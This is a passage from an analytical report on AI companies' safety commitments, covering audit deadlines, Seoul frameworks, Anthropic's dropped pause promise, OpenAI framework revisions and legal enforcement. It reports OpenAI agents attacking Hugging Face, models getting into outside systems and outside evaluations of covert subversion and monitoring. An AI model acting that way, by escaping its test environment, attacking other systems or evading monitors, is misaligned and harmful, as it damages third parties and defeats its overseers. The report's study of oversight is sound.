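The deadlines are also close together. A company that hires its auditor on 31 December gives the auditor a month to work before the committee reviews compliance, but one of OpenAI's outside assessors expects to need four months. Unless the auditors started early, most committees will have to base their first review on what management tells them. The minimum standards are due on the same day as the committee's meeting, so directors might be reviewing compliance with standards that the company adopted that day.

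It is also unclear who decides what "minimum" means. The statement calls the standards "internal", which suggests that each company can write its own. If so, six companies could each meet the January date with a different minimum.

The dates are still an improvement. Political Wire quotes the news site Semafor's report that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement, which seems right in one respect. From 1 January, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and any company without one will have missed a date it accepted. In November, that company could have said the work was under way.

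Setting dates so late also helped any company that had done nothing in the 65 days since the signing. On 3 December it got another 28 days to hire an auditor without being late. It is fairer to count from the signing, when the companies made the promise, and to judge each company on 31 December by what it did in the full 93 days.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed from the start that each would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. METR's index of frameworks shows the progress of 20 organisations at about that time. It lists a draft that xAI published in February and a trial version of OpenAI's framework that the company replaced in April, so it must date from between those two events.

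| Position in early 2025 | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Had published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Had published a draft | xAI |
| Had published something else | IBM, Samsung |
| Had published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Nvidia, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Eleven of the 20 had therefore met the deadline or missed it by a few weeks at most, if xAI's draft counts.

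IBM and Samsung only partly met their commitments. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices but did not provide a framework for severe risks. Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. A company that mainly builds small models for phones may have little to write about catastrophic risk, but it could have explained that briefly.

Nvidia was late, with no framework in early 2025, but Stelling and colleagues scored one that December. The other six organisations that had no framework in early 2025 are not among the twelve companies in that study. Their absence suggests, but does not prove, that they had still not published one ten months after the deadline.

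All six of the Accord's signers also made the Seoul commitments. Around the Seoul deadline, five of them had at least a draft and Nvidia had nothing. One missed date is weak evidence for a prediction, but it is a reason to check Nvidia's progress first on 31 December.

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

The commitments companies made to the Biden White House had no deadlines, so researchers could only measure how much the companies had done so far. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text.

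| Commitment | Indicators | Example of what earned a point |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | Having outsiders attack the model |
| Sharing information | 4 | Telling governments about risks |
| Securing model weights | 3 | A programme to detect insider threats |
| Reports of flaws by outsiders | 2 | Paying people who find flaws |
| Labelling AI-generated content | 4 | Watermarks for images |
| Public reporting | 7 | Publishing a model's limitations |
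| Research on risks to society | 4 | Measures to protect children |
| Help with major social problems | 3 | Training for students and workers |

A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers collected each company's main documents, then searched for more with an AI tool and read what it found. They ignored leaks, press reports and other people's analysis. This made the comparison fairer in one way, because each company controlled the evidence about itself.

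The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13%. The six highest scorers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, and each scored at least 60%. At least one company earned full marks on six of the eight commitments, so it was possible to keep and document most of them.

Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The average implies that the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) earned about eight of the fifteen points available to them.

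The eleven companies that scored zero on securing their weights may still have protected them. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a zero on any other commitment could mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Secrecy is also more defensible in security than in most areas, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. But a company can confirm that it has a programme against insider threats without explaining how it works. Wang and colleagues think that companies could probably disclose more without harming their security, finances or reputation.

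Some zeros are for promises that did not fit the company. Several signers mostly used models built by others and had few model weights of their own to protect. Many of the promises also applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market or, for the companies that joined in September 2023, than their own best model. A company that built no such model had fewer obligations than its score implies.

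Differences in signing date also distort the ranking. The July 2023 signers had 17 months to act before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, whereas Apple, which joined in July 2024, had about five. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, perhaps because they had more time. They may also have needed to change less, since a company that helps draft a pledge can include things it already does.

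The scores don't show whether the pledge changed any company's behaviour, because a company that ran red-teaming exercises before July 2023 and continued afterwards got the same point as one that started because of its promise. To make this easier to judge, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing what they did about each part of it. For the Accord, that would be 29 March 2027. Under the December statement, the companies would disclose much less, because they agreed to announce only one of the five dated items, the plan for technical controls.

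These scores describe the end of 2024. Stelling and colleagues' newer study grades frameworks, not whether companies kept their promises to the White House.

### The embedded evaluator pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host independent embedded evaluators with the same access as its employees. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI announced its first agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

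The writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected the terms and the reactions to them on his Substack, thezvi.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets priorities within that run; the two have yet to agree on the scope of a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring |
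| Transluce | How good and how complete OpenAI's alignment tests are | Six weeks; it may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, so that OpenAI can find and correct faults | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

Depending on the task, the assessors can examine saved versions of a model from different stages of training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. Apollo will use such evidence to test four claims about whether training rewarded subversion, whether hard testing can provoke it, whether models have tried it during OpenAI's own use, and whether it would be visible in a model's reasoning.

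Under their publication terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule for what employees tell Apollo is stricter. If an engineer mentions that the company switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so readers would know that something was left out but not what it was.

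Apollo's reports will be easier to trust if they state how much the redactions mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on an earlier exercise with four developers, includes such a statement. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he says the agreements do not fulfil Altman's pledge. The projects are short, and OpenAI does not let the assessors read its internal Slack messages and limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. METR had asked to study internal incidents such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI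 models. OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower than METR's proposal.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed also see the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside auditors haggling with the company over small improvements in access during his last week there. Altman had already promised access like an employee's, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The three know the subject first-hand because they worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They also have a grievance, because OpenAI apparently dismissed them over how they shared information with outside safety partners. Mowshowitz worries that the dismissals will make current staff more guarded with the new assessors.

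OpenAI says it designed the arrangements with the assessors' input to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that the industry has no standard for such work yet. It could add that "employee-level" is a vague measure. Most employees of a large AI company cannot see everything either, and few can examine unreleased models and training data as freely as these assessors will.

The critics are nevertheless right about Altman's pledge, which OpenAI has so far kept only in part. OpenAI itself says the access covers "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use. An employee can also stay for years and ask a colleague in another team about a rumour, which an assessor with a fixed topic and six weeks cannot do.

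OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz accepts that they plausibly meet the Accord's looser requirement for an outside assessor. If they do, OpenAI hired its auditors 45 days before the December deadline. The same four agreements would then be early under the Accord, though late under Altman's stricter pledge, which gives a company in this position a reason to talk about the looser commitment.

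Altman's pledge had no deadline, so OpenAI can still keep it in full. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin considers the METR project very narrow, but he thinks the collaborations are reasonable and would be good as a first step towards broader ones. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second project of about eight weeks in early 2027, with wider access and information on how test results affect release decisions. If that happens and METR gets its broader assessment, the November agreements will look like preparation for fuller outside testing. If OpenAI only repeats the same narrow projects, it will in effect have reduced Altman's pledge without withdrawing it.

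Anthropic made the pledge first, and the same details matter in its case: how long the evaluators stay, what they can see, whom they can question and what they may publish.

### Why companies deliver late

Technical difficulty is a good explanation for the slow progress on controls but a poor one for the missing Seoul frameworks, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published examples in 2023 and much smaller companies such as Magic managed to write one. It also does not explain the limits on OpenAI's assessors. In METR's exercise of February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave an outside organisation access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. All four companies had therefore solved much of the practical problem of giving outsiders access months before the September pledges.

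A shortage of qualified auditors is more plausible, especially when six companies are trying to hire them by the same day. If each company wanted a team like Apollo's at OpenAI, together they would need 36 people for four months. A shortage could explain why some projects are short or start late, but not why an assessor already on site would be denied a Slack account.

Legal caution probably explains some of the wording. A company has good reasons to settle who may see its secrets before outsiders arrive, and Apollo's rule about employees' remarks looks like a legal precaution against publishing hearsay. Wang and colleagues add that companies sometimes lack the right to disclose information they have shared with governments or other companies. Such caution can easily explain a few weeks of negotiation, but it is a less convincing reason to keep assessors away from a whole subject, such as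 whether the company keeps its own safety promises.

Competition can both slow and encourage work on safety commitments. A developer that spends time on safeguards may fall behind one that does not, so each has a reason to wait for the others. A common deadline reduces this problem. The Seoul companies that competed hardest, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were still among those that published frameworks. Competition for a good reputation may even have helped, since Altman matched Anthropic's pledge almost at once. However, a rival's announcement puts much more pressure on a company to make its own announcement than to deliver on it.

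None of these promises carried a penalty, which is why Nvidia faced so few consequences for missing the Seoul deadline. The lack of a penalty cannot explain why Meta met that deadline and Nvidia didn't, because it applied to both companies. Without a penalty for delay, small obstacles such as a busy legal department or a vacant post can hold up a promise for months, without anyone in the company deciding to break it.

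The companies did better where outsiders could easily see the result. At least ten of 20 organisations published a Seoul framework more or less on time, which anyone could check. The average score was 17% for guarding model weights, which almost nobody outside a company could check. Companies may neglect what outsiders cannot see, or they may do the work without disclosing it. An auditor with access to the security team could tell which, but a reader of public documents cannot.

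## Commitments weakened or withdrawn

In February 2026, Anthropic decided to drop the best-known promise in its safety policy, which was to stop training and releasing models if it could not make them safe enough. In 2025, OpenAI had loosened parts of its own framework, and the US government had revoked a reporting requirement.

### How to judge a change

Developers write safety frameworks before they know which dangers their models will pose, so they have to revise the frameworks later. Some revisions that look like retreats are sensible. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic raised the maximum time between full rounds of testing from three months to six in October 2024, because the shorter limit had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing well.

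Removing a safeguard without replacing it with an equivalent is a reversal, even if the company is candid about it. Five questions help to judge whether a company treated people fairly when it made a change.

| Question | Answer in the company's favour | Why the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company disclose that it could amend the promise? | Yes, where readers of the promise would notice | Almost every voluntary policy includes this power |
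| Did it make the change before the promise came due? | Yes, long before | A company can see an expensive duty coming and act early |
| Who approved the change? | People other than the executives whom the promise restrained | The approvers may want the same thing as the executives |
| Did it publish its reasons? | Yes, along with both texts | A company can find good reasons for a change it wanted anyway |
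| Did others rely on the old text? | No, or they had time to adjust | Some may have read more into the promise than it contained |

Disclosing the power to amend commitments is so common that it does very little to excuse a change. The timing of a change is more revealing. Anthropic made two awkwardly timed changes in spring 2025, shortly before it first applied a stricter set of safeguards in May. On 31 March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level of safeguards by the time it developed models that needed the current level. On 14 May it stopped requiring its new security to withstand "sophisticated insiders", meaning staff who could get access to the systems that process model weights.

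Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model and that it was concerned about large numbers of people misusing one. The explanation is plausible, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter levels for more dangerous models. ASL-3 applied, for instance, to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. ASL-3 safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights from most thieves, though not from states that targeted Anthropic specifically.

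If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not provide immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers. If those were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. The policy included exercises to prepare staff for a pause.

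Version 3.0 replaced most of this on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | To carry out the company's own plans; the more ambitious safeguards are recommendations to the whole industry |
| Pausing | "We will pause training" until the required security is in place | Delay in two situations, both defined by what competitors have done |
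| Weaker safeguards at a competitor | A footnote lets Anthropic lower its own | A central reason for the new policy |
| Protection from theft by states | Required, at minimum, for models that dramatically speed up AI progress | Recommended to the industry |
| Notice to the board and the Trust | Before the company goes ahead | Promptly after executives decide |

GovAI points out that Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, so the promises it gave up were about future models. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to commit to strong safeguards by default and reserve the right to lower them if competitors had weaker ones. It now commits to less by default, and promises more only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

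Version 3.0 also dropped radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyber operations from its list of risks. Cyber operations had only been under assessment, but their omission looks worse now that several developers, including Anthropic, have disclosed that their models got into outside computer systems.

### The conditions tied to competitors

Both duties to delay concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one year. The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic must then delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic must then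 contain the risk at least as well as they have, and delay until it can.

Anthropic makes a third promise, to try seriously to match any competitor's safeguard that is significantly better than its own and that it could adopt at similar cost. It will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model and one competitor, with poor safeguards, is a month behind. The first duty does not apply because Anthropic lacks a significant lead, nor does the second, because the competitor has not contained the risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the most likely situation and expects that Anthropic would proceed. It would still have to follow the Risk Report procedure for marginal risk arguments.

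The evidence would also be hard to find, because developers keep their unreleased models secret. Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough to tell whether either situation applies. Since the duty requires clear evidence about other companies, it will seldom take effect.

### What the board and the Trust did

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had the same amendment rule as the current version. If the company followed that rule, the directors approved version 3.0 and the trustees could only advise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who propose changes, were also the officers whom the old promise restrained most directly.

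In exchange, the board and the Trust gained a vote on Risk Reports that depend heavily on a marginal risk argument. But both lost the advance notice of ordinary decisions that had given them at least a short time to object under version 2.2.

Within a few months, Anthropic made clear in version 3.1 that it could still choose to pause, and in version 3.2 it gave the Trust its powers over external review. These amendments help outsiders and trustees scrutinise a decision to continue, but they do not restore the general duty to stop.

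### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who led development of version 3.0, defended it in detail, and GovAI examined the case for and against it. Karnofsky argues from five main premises that the change is an improvement, not a sad necessity.

**Anthropic never promised to pause regardless of what others did.** Karnofsky points out that its policy always had an exception for reckless competitors, though he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a stronger commitment. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency". The second version of the policy widened it to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. To use the exception, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to act.

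However, the exception was in a footnote, while the first page announced a public commitment. Anthropic also did not invoke the exception. In Version 3.0, it describes the situation in which careful developers stop and careless ones continue, and concedes that this "has not yet arisen". Because the exception was for an emergency, it is a poor justification for abolishing the rule before one happens.

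A pause by Anthropic alone would not make the world safer, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. GovAI agrees that this is a real problem, but replies that a pause would be a credible warning and could prompt governments to act.

Karnofsky doubts that anyone would listen to a company that paused, because the evidence is likely to stay ambiguous for a long time. Anthropic gives the example of biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't show that the risk is low, but even a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high. A company that stopped on such evidence might look alarmist. Nobody can test whether others would listen without a pause, and the assumption that they wouldn't is convenient for a company that wants to keep going.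 OpenAI's short pauses later in 2026 showed that a developer could stop some training without waiting for its competitors, but they lasted weeks rather than the years Karnofsky was worried about.

**Some of the safeguards were out of reach.** Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which called its highest security standard, SL5, "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky believed that a company could protect itself against states in the time available only by pausing or slowing drastically. This is a serious difficulty, but SL5 is a weaker example of it than it seems, because version 3.0 recommends that the industry meet roughly SL4, one level lower. Anthropic could have retained a firm promise to reach SL4 without claiming it could reach SL5.

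**Severe consequences distort risk assessment.** Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop work, so its staff were under pressure to conclude that the model had not crossed it. Karnofsky does not think they made unreasonable judgments, but he felt the pressure himself. Mowshowitz relays a critic's reply that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause, its experiment in governing itself has failed. The concern about pressure is persuasive, but it supports having outsiders measure those capabilities at least as well as it supports dropping the pause.

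Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it grades itself. The goals include having world-class internal red-teaming by 1 January 2027 and improving security across the company by July 2027. Karnofsky thinks staff work harder towards goals they can achieve than towards a standard they expect to miss.

The goals are not binding, and Anthropic decides whether it has met them. Mowshowitz's larger complaint is that nothing in the policy automatically stops a release. The policy has replaced its strict safeguards with a recommendation that developers make "a strong argument" for safety, and Anthropic judges its own argument. He also thinks the company may lose the practical ability to pause now that it no longer promises to maintain that ability. GovAI suggests promises that Anthropic could easily have made on its own, such as minimum staffing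 for the Roadmap's goals or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain capability.

GovAI viewed the update more favourably after studying it more closely. It preferred an honest policy to one that Anthropic would not follow, and it valued the new reports, particularly because they cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use. It still worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments but not the reporting.

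### Whether an amendable promise can bind

A broader criticism is that the old promise never constrained Anthropic, because the company could change its policy whenever the board agreed. Mowshowitz insists on putting "commitment" in quotation marks for anything in version 3.0 until Anthropic names something that it cannot change as needed, or that it can change only through a slower and clearer procedure.

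Anthropic could change the policy, but not easily. Karnofsky began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and needed a year. The claim that a removable rule has no force is the weaker part of the argument, because people often keep rules they could change when changing them would take time and be embarrassing. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and these filters affected products that customers were already paying for.

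An amendable promise therefore generally binds a developer only when keeping it is easier than amending it. Building the filters was easier than rewriting the policy to avoid them. A pause that might last for years would have been far more burdensome than a rewrite, so the promise was weakest in the case that critics cared about most.

This also means the public lost less in February 2026 than the old wording suggests. GovAI was less alarmed than it might have been because it had already thought a real pause unlikely. Those who took the promise at face value have the strongest complaint. According to Mowshowitz, many people relied on it when making important decisions. For example, an engineer who joined Anthropic partly because it had promised to stop could have chosen another employer.

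Of the five questions, Anthropic did best on publishing its reasons. It also made the change before the promise applied, although Karnofsky says its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. It did worst on reliance, because it had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. Version 3.0 revised much of the policy, but it reversed the promise to pause.

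### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI disclosed from the start that its framework could change. The introduction to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) calls it "a living document". The company replaced it on 15 April 2025 with version 2, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a new clause. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to meet four conditions:

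1. Confirm rigorously that the risks in the world have changed.
2. Acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
3. Assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. Keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

The clause resembles Anthropic's old footnote. It did not lower any safeguard in April 2025, but it set out when OpenAI might lower one, which is better than lowering one without notice. The second condition is the most useful to outsiders because they can check it.

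The third condition is easier to meet than it looks. Once one dangerous model is on sale, a second may add little to the overall risk, and a third developer could then point to both. The fourth condition is supposed to limit this, but it does not specify what the safeguards must be more protective than. If OpenAI means the competitor's safeguards, its own could be stronger than a reckless company's and still be inadequate.

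OpenAI retreated more directly in the same update. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. Under the 2023 framework, a model reached the Critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, published on thezvi, Mowshowitz agrees that society has to deal with much of this problem but does not accept that this excuses the developer. By removing the category, OpenAI withdrew its promise to hold back models because of this risk, even if it addresses manipulation in other ways.

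Other parts of version 2 were improvements. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to misaligned models that only OpenAI's staff use. But the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that they worked, so AI Lab Watch did not consider the framework much of a commitment. A company that promises adequate safeguards without defining "adequate" can hardly break that promise and has little need to amend it.

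### The rewrite of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the decision to OpenAI's finding that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and to an unreleased model's breach of Hugging Face during a test.

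This time OpenAI's practice became stricter. It introduced monitoring that examines every token (roughly, each word or piece of a word) a model processes and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed. OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as its Sol model. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

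OpenAI seems to have changed its practice before updating its written framework. When it placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, describes further changes. The company now prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from internal use to public release.

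Stricter practice protects people even if no framework mentions it. But until OpenAI writes these measures into a versioned policy, it could relax them without leaving an earlier text to compare. The rewrite also may not change OpenAI's legal position, because the statutory limits on changing a framework apply to a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI designates as its framework under California law.

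### The dispute over the preparedness team

A company can also weaken a commitment without changing its text, by reassigning the people who carry it out. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

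OpenAI denied the *Financial Times* report about its Preparedness team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, quotes a spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company says it has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, who all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report. Constantin's article originally repeated the newspaper's account, and Constantin's outlet acknowledged in an update that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first.

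Neither account disputes that OpenAI gave responsibility for biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams, and apparently nobody lost a job. They disagree about whether people who are spread across several teams but share one boss are still a team. Specialists who sit with the engineers may influence a model earlier, but a separate team can see how one risk affects another, and its members' promotions do not depend on the people who want to ship the product.

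This evidence does not establish that OpenAI broke a promise. It matters more whether anyone below Jain still has the time and authority to assess all of a model's risks together. This also matters for the Accord, under which OpenAI must have an internal team by 31 December to monitor model safety. The same scattered specialists could arguably count as that team.

### The executive order that Trump revoked

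Governments withdraw safety measures too, sometimes faster than companies. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that went beyond that summer's voluntary pledges. It required the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry, to make developers report their training plans, their protections for model weights, and their red-teaming results to the government. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, probably more than any developer had used at the time.

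In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make this reporting quarterly. It had not finished the rule when Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order the same day. A second order, three days later, described such policies as barriers to American innovation. It told officials to review agencies' actions under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new approach.

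The revocation removed the instruction that the reporting duty was based on. It did not repeal the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try to impose the duty again. It also left the companies' 2023 pledges in place, and arguably prolonged them, because the pledges were to last only until similar regulations came into force.

Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke Biden's order, and he could do so without a vote in Congress or the agreement of the officials who would have read the reports. The order lasted less than 15 months, about half as long as Anthropic's voluntary promise to pause. In June 2026 Trump set up the voluntary review of frontier models, through which the government began to request some of what it had earlier planned to make mandatory.

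### Approval of a retreat

Anthropic's board has used its power to approve amendments both to tighten the safety policy and to loosen it. Because the board had to approve the change, two executives could not drop the pause by themselves, and the directors became answerable for the decision. But the amendment rule specifies only who must agree to a change. It does not require the new text to be as safe as the old one, so a board that shares management's view of the competition can properly approve weaker commitments.

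OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can reverse decisions but need not approve them, so the April 2025 clause on competitors could take effect even if its members never discussed it. Biden's executive order had even less protection, because the president who revoked it did not need anyone else's consent.

Boards could make promises harder to weaken than to strengthen. For example, Anthropic's directors might keep the power to add a safeguard on their own but require the Trust's consent and 90 days' public notice to remove one. Employees and outsiders could then object before the change took effect. Karnofsky would probably see a danger in this, since he thinks the old policy was so hard to change that harmful rules stayed in place too long. An exception for changes that the Trust agrees are urgent would partly address his concern. The trustees own no shares in the company, so they have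 less reason than its executives to call a delay harmful because it is expensive.

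## Who can enforce a commitment that no safety statute requires

Suppose a developer announces in January that an independent auditor will examine each of its frontier models before release, and its board adopts the promise in February. In June a competitor is about to launch, the auditor needs another six weeks, and the chief executive releases the new model without the audit. The developer is a Delaware public benefit corporation with listed shares, and no AI safety law requires the audit.

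Nobody can sue a company merely for breaking a public safety commitment. Such a promise is not usually a contract, because the public gave nothing in return. Courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise for someone who reasonably relied on it and lost something as a result, but few people could show that reading about a promised audit changed what they did. Anyone else needs a legal ground that does not depend on the promise being binding.

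| Who could act | Legal ground | What they would have to prove | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | Authority over officers | Nothing in court, but a majority must agree | Dismissal, a lost bonus, withdrawal of the model |
| A shareholder, on the company's behalf | Directors' duty of oversight | Bad faith | Damages paid to the company |
| Shareholders with a minimum holding | Duty to balance interests | That the directors' decision was uninformed, conflicted or irrational | A court order |
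| Investors who bought shares | Securities law | A false statement that mattered to investors, and often intent or recklessness | Damages paid to investors |
| Consumer-protection authorities | Law against unfair or deceptive practices | A claim likely to mislead customers about something important to them | An order, sometimes penalties |
| Customers | Contract | That the audit was a term of their contract | Termination, a refund or damages |

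### What the directors could do

The board can act fastest because it does not need to persuade a judge. A majority of directors could dismiss the chief executive, cancel a bonus or order staff to withdraw the model until the auditor finishes. Because the directors adopted the promise in February, the chief executive could not easily claim to have had the authority to drop it.

The company could also sue its chief executive. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. But the directors normally decide whether the company sues, and they may not want to publicise their own failure to control management.

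Sharma recommends that boards decide the consequences in advance, with prompt reporting to the responsible committee, a plan to correct the problem and clear penalties for an unauthorised override. This is sensible because a board that waits until after a successful launch would have to punish someone who has just made the company a lot of money.

### Suing directors for poor oversight

If the directors do nothing, a shareholder can try to sue them on the company's behalf. The standard comes from *In re Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case about a healthcare company accused of paying doctors to refer patients. Directors are liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system to alert them to serious problems, or if they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. The judge called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

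The plaintiff must show bad faith, so even gross carelessness is not enough. The claim also belongs to the company, so a shareholder must first ask the board to sue, or allege specific facts showing that at least half the directors could not judge such a request fairly. Shareholders can inspect some company records beforehand, but they usually cannot question witnesses until they have met this requirement.

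In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a Caremark claim to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had been linked to three deaths. Food safety was essential to the business, but the board had no committee for it and no regular process for discussing it.

A developer with a working safety committee is in a much better position than Blue Bell was. The committees promised by the Accord's signers would help directors show that they had tried to stay informed. But they would also make it harder for directors to claim ignorance, since an auditor's warning in a committee's papers is good evidence that its members knew of a danger.

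In the hypothetical, the plaintiff would therefore look for the committee's minutes from before June. If the directors heard that the audit would be late and accepted the delay after discussing it, a judge would probably treat this as a business decision. The case would be stronger if the directors knew that the model had repeatedly broken out of its test environment and did not ask what anyone was doing about it.

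Caremark claims are also strongest when directors tolerated breaches of the law, and skipping a voluntary audit does not break the law. If the unaudited model then hacked into another company, the plaintiff could argue that the directors had ignored a risk of unlawful conduct. The January promise would be useful evidence that the company had foreseen the risk.

The attack on Hugging Face illustrates what a Caremark plaintiff would need to prove. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to an evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. These events are evidence of what staff knew, but a plaintiff would also have to show that directors knew, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether its Safety and Security Committee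 heard about the earlier incidents.

Boeing's directors settled a Caremark suit over the 737 Max for $237.5 million in 2021. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing, and the families of those killed in the crashes had to bring separate claims. A successful suit over an AI audit would likewise compensate the developer, and indirectly its shareholders, including the founders, rather than the people its model had harmed.

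### Suing over the balance of interests

Shareholders in a public benefit corporation can also sue the directors for failing to balance profit with the public interest. Under Delaware law, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At that price, 20,583 shares would meet the $2 million threshold.

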